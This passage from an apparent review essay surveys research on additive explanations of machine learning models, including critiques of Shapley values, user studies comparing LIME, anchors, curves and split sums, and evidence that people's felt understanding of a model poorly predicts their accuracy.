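Two other papers reject Shapley values on stricter grounds. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no irreducible rule for the prediction, meaning a set of facts that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any fact were dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones can have values of zero. *A Refutation* also proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number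 of variables, an irrelevant feature can get a higher value than a relevant one.

At the OR bank, a job alone guarantees approval, so if an applicant has a job, her lack of a guarantor doesn't affect the decision. Measured from the average prediction, the missing guarantor still contributes −0.125. A defender would find this reasonable, because people without a guarantor are less likely to be approved when nothing else is known about them. But an auditor who asks what secured this approval needs the rule, and the −0.125 is misleading for that purpose.

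### From one case to other cases

Mathematics cannot show whether people mistake a contribution for the effect of a change, and the evidence that they do consists mainly of examples. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a paper on cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's overall survival result. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the Shapley values could not establish this conclusion, not that it was false. Still, the example shows that experts have read contributions this way in published work.

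Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat the explanation of one case as a general rule. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Chromik and colleagues that people inferred how a model works in general from additive explanations of single predictions. This may be why people learned less about BERT from LIME than from fixed word weights in the hotel review experiment by Arora and colleagues, though the experiment did not test this.

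### Taking the model's behaviour as a fact about the world

An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model has learned something false. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists notice this. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature. The curve for age, for example, can raise the prediction up to a point and then lower it. The other five used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees.

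The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model then learned that being 38 goes with a high income. Each participant answered questions about the affected features and got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
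|---|---|
| The data may be out of date | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Many high earners are listed as 38 | 4 |
| Education appears twice, as two features | 3 |
| Working hours are grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

The question about old data nearly gave away the answer by asking whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work well on current data. On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at age 38, did not know the reason for it, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart described the model correctly, but the participant took it as a reason to believe the pattern.

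In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, one participant approved of the model for predicting higher incomes for widowed people, "since they are more likely to inherit assets." Only 14% of participants were neutral about deploying the model and 18% were against it. The researchers had rearranged the feature names for some participants so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it.

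Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the scale of contributions in the explanation of a single case, and another 16.4% gave a partly correct description. More than half described it incorrectly, often mistaking the contributions for the model's predictions or the true labels.

This is good evidence that people with training accept explanations they have not understood, but weaker evidence that explanations cause them to miss faults, because no participants looked for the faults without an explanation. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

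A duplicated feature, like the education feature that eight of the 11 missed, can also distort the contributions. Kumar and colleagues give formulas for this effect in a version of Shapley values that lets one feature carry information about another. If the AND bank records the guarantor twice, under two names, the job's contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and each guarantor entry gets 0.17. The guarantor's total share falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although the bank treats every applicant exactly as before. If the duplicated feature were sensitive, such as ethnicity, two fairness audits of the same decisions could produce different figures.

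When features are merely correlated, retraining the model can change which one it relies on more. One model may rely more on education and another, equally accurate, more on occupation. Any ranking of the two features must either change between the models or be wrong about one of them, so the only way to avoid both problems is to leave the features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A reader who concludes from one model that education matters more than occupation for income may therefore be describing only how that model's training happened to turn out.

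### Overlooking what the explanation leaves out

Experiments give the best evidence for a fourth kind of mistake, filling in information that the explanation does not contain or forgetting that it is missing. Xuan and colleagues tested this directly with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease. For each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation.

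One of the explanations was a bar chart of feature importance for the model as a whole. Participants could use it to check whether glucose was the most important factor, but not whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk, because the bars did not show direction.

| Explanation | Correct about what it contained |
|---|---|
| Chart of how two features change the prediction | 85% |
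| Feature importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | 50% |

People did much worse on statements they could not judge from the explanations. Even with the smallest change, the best of the four formats, only 39% correctly answered that they could not tell. This was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. With feature importance, participants who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who recognised that they could not.

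The data from Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are also more misleading. People recognised the limits of the smallest-change format significantly better than those of the two easier formats. But they were not significantly worse at recognising the limits of the easier formats than those of showing the model itself, which they found hardest to understand. Participants who understood more of what the explanations contained were also not significantly worse at recognising what was missing. The statements differed between formats, so some may have been harder.

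The general finding, that people read too much into explanations, is much stronger, though the chart may not be the only cause. Many people know that a high body mass index goes with diabetes, and may have answered from that knowledge. For an auditor, this is still a mistake, because the model might have learned the opposite. Signed contributions would have prevented part of it by showing a direction for each case, but a reader could easily misinterpret that direction too, as the example of the debts shows.

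Experts also overlook what is missing. Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The illusion of predictability*, surveyed 257 academic economists about the results of a regression, the standard method for fitting a linear model to data. The model had only one feature, so it required almost no adding:

outcome = constant + weight × value + leftover

A precisely estimated weight can be of little use for comparing two people, because the leftover, the part of each person's outcome that the model does not explain, can be much larger. Suppose an extra year of school goes with 1,000 more in annual earnings on average, and researchers know this figure to within 70. If people with the same schooling typically differ by 30,000, a person with one more year of school than another has only about a 51% chance of earning more.

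In one question from an earlier version of the paper, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), the 95% confidence interval for the weight ran from 0.936 to 1.067, and economists had to give the probability that someone with a value of 1 would have an outcome above 0.936. The correct answer is much lower than the 97.5% the interval suggests, because the interval describes uncertainty about the average effect and individual outcomes vary far more. Many economists underestimated the uncertainty because they ignored the leftover variation in individual outcomes. Adding a graph of the data to the usual statistics helped little, but economists who saw only the graph were substantially more accurate.

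The model in this survey was correct, and the respondents were professionals who use such models in their work, so the survey is strong evidence about how people predict outcomes from a linear model. An auditor faces the same problem whenever she uses a model's output to judge what will happen to a person. If she wants to predict only the output, she faces the problem with LIME, whose sum only approximates the output, but not with an exact sum.

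Auditors can also miss a feature that a model relies on if it is absent from the cases they examine. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of children's hands. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. They then compared these models' explanations with those of normal models, using images without the cue. None of the methods they tested could conclusively identify the models that relied on a cue. When images did contain a cue, attribution methods sometimes highlighted it even for models that did not use it.

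Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some participants were warned that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. None of the three types of explanation helped unwarned participants detect the problem. Only one type helped those who had been warned, and only when the cues were visible. This type measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, so the user has to suspect the right concept first.

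This user study used SmoothGrad, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction but does not give contributions that add up to the output. The result therefore applies only indirectly to additive explanations. Researchers also disagree about how general it is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanation methods and concludes that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But it does not test whether people would notice the cues these methods reveal.

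Ribeiro and colleagues reported success with newsgroup posts, which is compatible with these failures because "Posting" was a common word and plainly unrelated to religion. An auditor will find it harder to notice a cue that is rare or hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Adebayo and colleagues advise people who suspect that a model relies on a visible cue to take inputs that contain the cue and explain the model's output for the class it associates with that cue.

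## Which explanation formats help people predict a model?

Some mistakes in reading a sum come from its format. A LIME explanation holds only for cases similar to the one it explains, but its list of contributions does not show how similar they must be. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses the film review "This movie is not bad" as an example. LIME gives "not" a positive contribution there, so a reader may wrongly expect "not" to raise the score of a review containing "not good" too.

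A different format might prevent such mistakes or spare readers some of the arithmetic. Researchers have tried replacing the sum with rules, shortening it, drawing each term as a curve, and splitting one sum into two. Many of their experiments gave every participant an explanation, so they can show which of two formats works better but not whether either works better than no explanation.

### Rules against sums

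Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a kind of rule called an anchor, a set of conditions that almost guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will call it positive. To test a rule, the method keeps the words in the rule, swaps the others for similar words, and checks whether the prediction stays the same at least 95% of the time. Among the rules it finds that pass, the method picks the one that applies to the most cases. A reader can see at once whether the rule applies and needs no arithmetic to use it.

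The researchers tested anchors against LIME with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's output for people's incomes, whether released prisoners would reoffend, and questions about two photos. For incomes and reoffending, they first looked at ten of the model's predictions and predicted its output for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Each student used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. The researchers asked them to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

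| Task | Answered, LIME | Answered, rule | Right when answering, LIME | Right when answering, rule | Right out of all cases, LIME | Right out of all cases, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, one explanation | 89% | 43% | 68% | 100% | 61% | 43% |
| Incomes, two explanations | 79% | 62% | 90% | 87% | 71% | 54% |
| Reoffending, one explanation | 55% | 25% | 98% | 98% | 54% | 24% |
| Reoffending, two explanations | 63% | 45% | 73% | 96% | 46% | 43% |
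| First photo | 72% | 32% | 58% | 93% | 41% | 30% |
| Second photo | 54% | 27% | 76% | 99% | 41% | 27% |

When they answered, students given rules were right at least 87% of the time, while those given LIME explanations were right 58% to 98% of the time. Students with rules were also faster, taking 4 to 19 seconds per prediction compared with 9 to 38 with LIME. For the first photo, LIME lowered students' accuracy from 62% before they saw any explanation to 58% afterwards, even as the share of questions they answered rose from 40% to 72%.

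The last two columns show the share of all questions that students predicted correctly, which is the share answered times the share right. By this measure, students with LIME did better in all six comparisons, because students with rules so often declined to answer. Which format is better therefore depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is. For the first photo, students with LIME were wrong on 30% of all the questions, and students with rules on only 2%. An auditor who can run the model whenever she is unsure should prefer the rules, because running it takes a few seconds, while false confidence may lead her to skip the check.

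Rules also cover few cases. In tests with simulated readers on nine combinations of model and dataset, the average rule applied to between 1% and 29% of new cases, depending on the combination. A carefully chosen set of ten rules could cover about half the cases for one of the models. Rules are least useful near the point where the model's answer flips. The model gave one man a 57% chance of a high income, and the rule for his case needed nine conditions, including his age group, occupation and country, so it applies to almost nobody else.

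### Why a second contest came out differently

*Evaluating Explainable AI* reports a test in which LIME did better than anchors. The test used the same income data, plus short extracts from film reviews, and compared five formats: LIME, anchors, prototype, decision boundary, and a combination of those four. The prototype format shows the known example that the model treats as most similar to the case. The decision boundary format changes the case step by step until the prediction flips.

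The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward simulation test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations for the new inputs, and they could not look back at the examples. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

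| Format | Income data | Film reviews | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets. Before the explanations, people were right 71% of the time on incomes and 63% on reviews. Only LIME's gain on the income data (p = 0.014) and the prototype's gain in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032) are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, one such result would be likely by chance. Each combination of format and dataset had only about four people, so the estimates are very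 uncertain. LIME's gain on incomes could plausibly be anything from 2 to 20 points, and its lead over anchors on that data could easily be due to chance.

Both studies can therefore be right, because they measured different things. Ribeiro and colleagues let people skip cases and scored only the ones they answered, which favours a narrow rule. In the later study, people had to answer every time. As a rough calculation, suppose the students in the first study had flipped a coin for every income or reoffending case they skipped. In the four comparisons, they would have scored 66%, 81%, 77% and 64% with LIME, and 72%, 73%, 62% and 71% with rules, so each format would have done better in two.

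The later study also made it harder to succeed without understanding the model. The researchers chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time, so people could not do well just by guessing the true income. They also asked people to remember 16 explanations instead of one or two, and some participants complained that this was difficult. Neither study had a group that went through every round without explanations, so some of the improvement over the first round may come from practice.

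One question about a film review shows how both formats can fail. The model had called the original review positive, but its answer changed to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME's explanation of the original had a base of 0.91 and five words that each contributed less than 0.04 in either direction. Even without the contributions of all three replaced words, the total would have stayed above 0.8, so a reader who added correctly would have expected no change. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the altered review. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after people saw an explanation.

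A decision tree avoids the anchor's main weakness because its rules cover every case. This may partly explain why participants in a study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues made better predictions about mushrooms when they saw a tree than when they saw weights. But a tree small enough to read can only approximate a complex model, and it still gives an answer where the approximation is wrong.

### Fewer terms or steadier ones

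The simplest way to make a long sum easier to follow is to remove terms, but the remaining ones may then describe the model less accurately. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* tests this trade-off. The researchers wrote the models themselves and created four kinds of explanation for them. Faithful explanations reproduce the model's output near a case as closely as possible. Sparse explanations have few nonzero numbers. Robust explanations change little from one case to the next. The fourth kind is both sparse and robust. For one case, the faithful numbers were −1.00, −0.96, 0.60 and 0.50, and the sparse numbers were −4.00, 0, 0 and 2.00. The robust numbers were −0.85, −0.82, 0.12 and 0.74, and they stayed the same for another case, while the faithful and sparse numbers changed.

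The researchers first simulated readers, some of whom could use only the two largest numbers. These simulations predicted that sparse explanations and faithful ones would work equally well for forward simulation when readers had time, and that sparse ones would work better when time was short. A reader who has time for only two multiplications can still use the whole explanation if the other numbers are zero.

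They then tested 156 people, about ten in each group. Participants diagnosed imaginary aliens as healthy or sick, so nobody could rely on what they knew about medicine. An explanation gave a number for each of the alien's measurements. Participants could get the answer by multiplying each measurement by its number and adding the results. Participants practised on 10 cases and then predicted 30 more.

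Without time pressure, people given sparse explanations did about as well as people given faithful ones, as the simulations had predicted. With only ten people per group, though, this is weak evidence that the two are equal. With time pressure, none of the differences among all participants were significant. Sparse explanations showed the expected advantage over faithful ones only when the researchers looked at the better-scoring half of each group (p < 0.01). Even in that half, faithful explanations did not beat the two robust kinds, although the simulations had predicted they would.

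The results for the better-scoring half make the differences between groups look more certain than they are, because the researchers selected these people by their scores. This left about five people per group and removed the low scores that made the groups overlap. The researchers' reason for selecting them is plausible, since some people seem to have found a way to use the explanation while others guessed. In one test, scores clustered around 30 and around 15 out of 30. But because of this selection, the benefit of fewer terms under time pressure is still mostly a prediction from simulations.

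Robust explanations did best in a counterfactual task, in which participants predicted whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. The model's score followed a steady trend with small waves on top. Suppose the score generally rises with pulse but dips slightly at a pulse of 70. A faithful explanation at 70 gives pulse a negative number, even though the score is higher at 80. A robust explanation leaves out the dip and gives the trend, which readers need to predict the effect of a larger change.

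Among all participants, however, robust explanations were significantly better only than sparse ones. There is also some doubt about why they helped. Several people who saw robust explanations wrote that they had not used them, and had instead worked out rules from the practice cases, such as that a faster pulse lowers the risk. The researchers suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, so people can study the examples instead. The researchers also chose a model with a clear trend because their simulations had shown an advantage for robust explanations there. Simulations of a model with waves but no trend showed no such clear advantage.

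### Curves instead of weights

In a generalised additive model, each feature has a curve instead of a weight. The prediction is still a sum, but the reader looks up each contribution on a graph and doesn't have to multiply. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and its curve for the number of rooms is at 10 for five rooms and 25 for seven. Going from five rooms to seven then adds 15 to the predicted price. With a weight of 7.5 per room, the reader would have to calculate 7.5 × 2 to get the same answer.

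Twelve curves are a lot to read, however. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compromise that removes the least useful features, turns some of the other curves into straight lines and smooths the rest. It measures a curve's complexity by counting the stretches between its turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. In a preliminary study with 305 people, a bar showing a weight took less time to read than a straight line on its own graph, so the display uses bars for the straight-line effects and graphs only for the curved ones.

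In the main study, each participant saw a model of Boston house prices as curves, as bars for a few weights, or as the mixture. To test their method under the best conditions, the researchers chose a mixture about as accurate as the full curves and about as quick to read as the bars. Participants studied the display, then tried to redraw it from memory. Afterwards they saw it again and answered questions about how much the price would change if one feature went from one value to another.

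People answered most accurately with the full set of curves, less accurately with the mixture, and least accurately with bars (p < 0.0001). But the full curves took longer to read and were harder to redraw from memory than the mixture, which matched the bars on both measures. An auditor would therefore do best with the full curves if she can keep the display in front of her, but better with the mixture if she has to remember it.

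People may have done badly with bars because a straight line misrepresents a curved effect or because they found the multiplication hard. Participants' comments suggest that the multiplication was the problem. One said that the bars left them "doing a large portion of the math", and another was confused that "increasing" a feature with a negative weight lowered the price.

People could answer these questions without adding up the terms, because only one contribution changed. The study shows that curves help people read a single term, but it did not test whether people could look up twelve heights and add them. Adding them should be about as hard as adding twelve contributions of any other kind. Participants were also unusually good at reading graphs, since only 398 of the 1,858 people who started passed the screening test. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen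 and colleagues, 2024) also studies the number of turning points, but relates it to how demanding people find the curves instead of how well people predict.

### Two sums instead of one

If features interact, even someone who reads a single sum perfectly will make wrong predictions. One solution is to give one sum for ordinary cases and another for exceptions. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) did this for a model of house prices near Seattle. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it used four features: bathrooms, living area, age and a grade for quality. The method finds the best point at which to divide the houses, here a living area of 2,500 square feet. In one version, a bathroom adds $16,000 to the price of a smaller house and $57,000 to that of a larger one. Readers can see this interaction without having to think about both features at once,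 since they only have to choose the right sum.

The researchers compared four formats:

- a single sum for all houses
- two separate sums, one for each size group
- a base sum for smaller houses, with additions to some weights for larger ones
- a new LIME explanation for each house

The third format is designed to be easy to remember. For example, a thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house, and a larger house gets another $120,000, for a total of $215,000. The method keeps as many of these extra amounts as possible at zero, so that people have fewer new numbers to learn.

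The 160 participants each predicted the model's price for 30 houses, half of them large. For each house, they made one prediction with the weights hidden and another with the explanation visible, then saw the model's price. The explanation included its own total, so nobody had to add anything for the second prediction.

| Format | Average error, explanation hidden | Average error, explanation visible |
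|---|---|---|
| Single sum | $270,100 | $145,100 |
| Other three formats together | $172,600 | $66,000 |

When the weights were hidden, people who had learned from a single sum missed the model's price by almost $100,000 more than the others. For large houses, people with either two-part format also did better than people with LIME. LIME was the closest to the model when the researchers tested the explanations without people, but its weights change with every house, so people could not apply them to other houses. In one LIME explanation, each step up in quality grade lowers the price by $7,100, which would be a poor guide to most other houses. In the BERT experiment by Arora and colleagues, people also learned more from fixed word weights than from LIME.

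People were equally accurate with separate sums and with a base sum plus additions, so the gain in accuracy came from having two sums. But people trained on the additions were faster, taking about as long per prediction as people with a single sum (47 seconds on average), compared with 56 seconds for separate sums and LIME.

The errors were large in every group, partly because big terms nearly cancelled. The sum started from a fixed adjustment of about −$1.04 million, while the average price was about $590,000, so the other terms had to total about $1.63 million on average. A reader who misjudges every term by 10% can miss the price by 10% of $2.67 million ($1.04 million plus $1.63 million), or $267,000. A higher starting point, such as the price of an average house, would avoid this, though Bo and colleagues did not test one.

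People shown the single sum would have done better by copying it. In tests without people, the sum was wrong by about $54,000 for smaller houses and $107,000 for larger ones. Copying it would therefore have given an error of about $81,000 on an even mixture of the two, assuming the houses in the experiment were typical, but participants were wrong by $145,100. They may have noticed that the sum was often wrong and tried to correct it without knowing whether it was too high or too low. In the other groups, errors were much closer to what copying would have given.

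Bo and colleagues tested only one division into two groups. Dividing every group again doubles the number of sums, so three divisions could produce eight. A model with many interactions would soon need more sums than anyone could learn. Researchers can also draw an interaction directly, as a grid coloured by the joint effect of two features. Abdul and colleagues left such displays to later work and expected them to be hard to read, because people have to compare areas and small differences in colour.

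### Ideas from psychology that these experiments did not test

Interactive tools let people change an input and see how the output changes. Bo and colleagues let every participant type in weights and see the resulting total, and everyone in the hotel review experiment by Arora and colleagues saw the model's confidence change as they edited. Neither experiment had a comparison group without these tools, so we can't tell from them whether the tools improved prediction.

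Showing two explained cases side by side might also help, since people tend to add when they compare two packages but average when they judge only one. None of the experiments in this section tested this. In the counterfactual test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people saw the original and altered inputs together but got an explanation only for the original.

Teaching people to add the numbers in an explanation may be the easiest improvement. In the alien experiment, the instructions explained what each number meant but not how to combine the numbers, and some participants never found a method. One thought that the measurements should match the numbers in the explanation. Others ignored the explanation and looked for the largest measurement. Juslin and colleagues gave people similar instructions with log odds, and their median participant gave perfect answers only after also learning to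 add. Teaching only half of the participants in an experiment to add could show how many of the errors with additive explanations come from the format and how many from missing instructions.

| Format | Task it helped with | Gain over no explanation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with explicit conditions | Forward simulation, if people may decline to answer | 13 to 45 points among answered cases, including any effect of practice | People answer fewer cases |
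| LIME for tables of data | Forward and counterfactual simulation combined | 11 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20) | No clear gain on text |
| Most similar known example | Counterfactual simulation | 10 points (1 to 18) | No gain in forward simulation |
| Signed bars for the case in question | Forward simulation while the bars are visible | 18 to 37 points | The bars give away the answer |
| Fixed word weights with a word list | Editing a text to lower the model's confidence | 14 points of confidence | No better at guessing the model's label |
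| Sparse sum | Possibly forward simulation under time pressure | Not measured | May describe the model less accurately |
| Robust sum | Predicting the direction of a change | Not measured | Misses local exceptions |
| A curve for each feature | Predicting the effect of changing one feature | Not measured | Slower to read and harder to remember |
| Two sums for two groups of cases | Forward simulation from memory | Not measured; error about $100,000 lower than with one sum, pooled with LIME | More numbers to learn |
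| Two explained cases side by side | Untested | Untested | Untested |

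## Does feeling that one understands a model go with being able to predict it?

Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model takes time and money, so many researchers instead ask people whether they understand the model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that studies of medical AI used to measure understanding. In one study, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment". Another asked which three factors had most influenced a cancer diagnosis, a question with a right answer. Agreeing that one understands a model shows only perceived understanding, which tends to be higher than people's predictions justify. People who report more understanding predict the model only slightly better, if at all.

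### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants gave themselves lower ratings after writing an explanation than before. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

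One possible cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together. Another is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the whole works. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, suspected that SHAP would encourage this second mistake, because a SHAP explanation names every feature but does not show how the features interact.

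### Rating, explaining and predicting a loan model

Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform. A random forest of 100 decision trees used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents, to predict each borrower's risk of missing a payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red shading for features that raised the predicted risk and blue for those that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed the feature's exact contribution. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a base of 32%. Participants could also load other requests or make up their own and see the prediction.

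Forty people took part by video call under supervision, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. Both groups rated their understanding of the model at several stages on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant knowing which features the model uses, 4 knowing their relative importance, and 7 knowing the effect of each value and the possible interactions.

| Average rating after | Supervised participants | Crowd workers |
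|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting eight cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants had learned something about the model, but they still got most of the eight test questions wrong on average. In six questions, they chose which of five bands the predicted risk fell into. In the other two, they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest risk out of three. Supervised participants got 2.85 questions right on average and crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. On the band questions, their answers were about one band off on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

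The crowd workers' ratings rose significantly after they saw the SHAP values. No group kept studying the predictions without explanations, so some of this rise may come from spending longer with the model. Without such a group, the experiment also can't show whether the SHAP values improved anyone's predictions.

Predicting the eight cases did not lower the ratings in either group, but seeing the results did. Among crowd workers, 67% lowered their rating by at least one point, and the average fell below its level before they saw any explanations. This makes sense, because a wrong prediction feels much like a right one until people see the result. They can choose a risk band with no idea of a borrower's risk, whereas trying to write down how the model works may get them stuck and make them notice a gap in their understanding.

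Writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the supervised group, who spent 10.9 minutes on it, while the crowd workers spent 6.7. Chromik and colleagues think people noticed the gaps in their knowledge only if they were willing to make the effort. But the supervised participants came from a university mailing list, and they may also have rated themselves more modestly because someone was watching.

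Six supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments show how explanations that add up features can mislead people. One decided early on that credit history affected the prediction independently of the other features, then found a case that contradicted this. Some remembered a rule about a combination of two features, such as self-employment and living in a rural area, and missed that a third feature mattered too.

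### Do people with higher ratings predict better?

The falling averages show that people had expected to do better than they did. A rating could still be useful if the people who rated themselves highest also predicted best. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) tested this with a bag-of-words classifier, which classifies a restaurant review as positive if its words' scores add up to more than zero. The classifier therefore makes some odd mistakes, such as classifying "There are better restaurants" as positive.

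Two hundred people saw the classifier's answers for 20 reviews, predicted its answers for new ones, and then rated six statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner." The correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Changes that affected how predictable people found the classifier did not affect how accurately they predicted its answers, and vice versa. People who saw each word's importance as a heatmap rated the classifier more predictable than people who saw the same information as bars, but they predicted no better. For two other groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, so that the same review could get different answers. These groups predicted worse than people whose classifier had no noise, but rated their classifier just as predictable.

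In a second analysis that accounted for trust and other factors, people with higher ratings did predict moderately better (p = 0.01), while people who trusted the system more predicted worse. Since people who find a system predictable also tend to trust it (r = 0.56), the two effects may have cancelled out in the simple correlation. But someone who has only an auditor's rating can't separate the two effects, so the correlation of 0.05 matters more in practice.

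The comparison of five explanation formats with 32 undergraduates gave a similar result. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. A rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change of between −3 and +5 percentage points in participants' accuracy, so there may be a small relationship or none. On the income data, LIME had the highest average rating (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy, but the combination of four formats had the second-highest rating (5.10) and almost no gain.

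How well people's ratings of their own understanding reflect their ability to predict a model may depend on whether the explanation is correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that stretch. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighting so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch. Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct highlighting and 52.5% with the least correct, where guessing would give 50%. Yet 37% of the people with the least correct highlighting still agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% of those with fully correct highlighting.

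With fully correct highlighting, people's answers to five questions about the explanations correlated with their accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. This was almost inevitable in the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, because their scores reflected little besides luck. The standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 percentage points, and guessing on all 20 questions would give about 11. Scores varied more in the group with 85% overlap (17.9 points), so luck does not explain the result there. An auditor usually can't tell whether an explanation is completely or only mostly correct, so she can't tell how much to trust her feeling of understanding it.

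Whether people can explain a model is also an unreliable sign of whether they can predict it. Among people shown fully correct highlighting, 23 predicted at least 80% of the cases correctly, but only 12 of them could describe the pattern the AI used. Some of the other 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words.

### Preferring one format and doing better with another

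Researchers also ask people which explanation they prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared preferences with performance in two experiments. A simulated AI classified photos of meals by whether the meal's fat content was above a certain level. There were two types of explanation, neither of them additive. One showed four meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

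In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision from the explanation. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed ingredients or similar meals, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation with explanations. This time, 63% preferred the ingredients. But when the recommendation was wrong, people were right only 48% of the time with the ingredients, compared with 63% with the similar meals, so most preferred the format that left them more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. Similarly, people in the apartment-price experiments had more confidence in one model, but their decisions did not reflect this.

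Buçinca and colleagues conclude that predicting an AI's decisions is a "proxy task" whose results may not carry over to real decisions. People asked to predict the AI must study the explanation, but people making their own decision can accept the recommendation without studying it. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the similar meals, as had most people in the prediction experiment. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. If so, the students who thought aloud for Bin Rawshan and colleagues may also have used explanations more carefully than they would have in silence.

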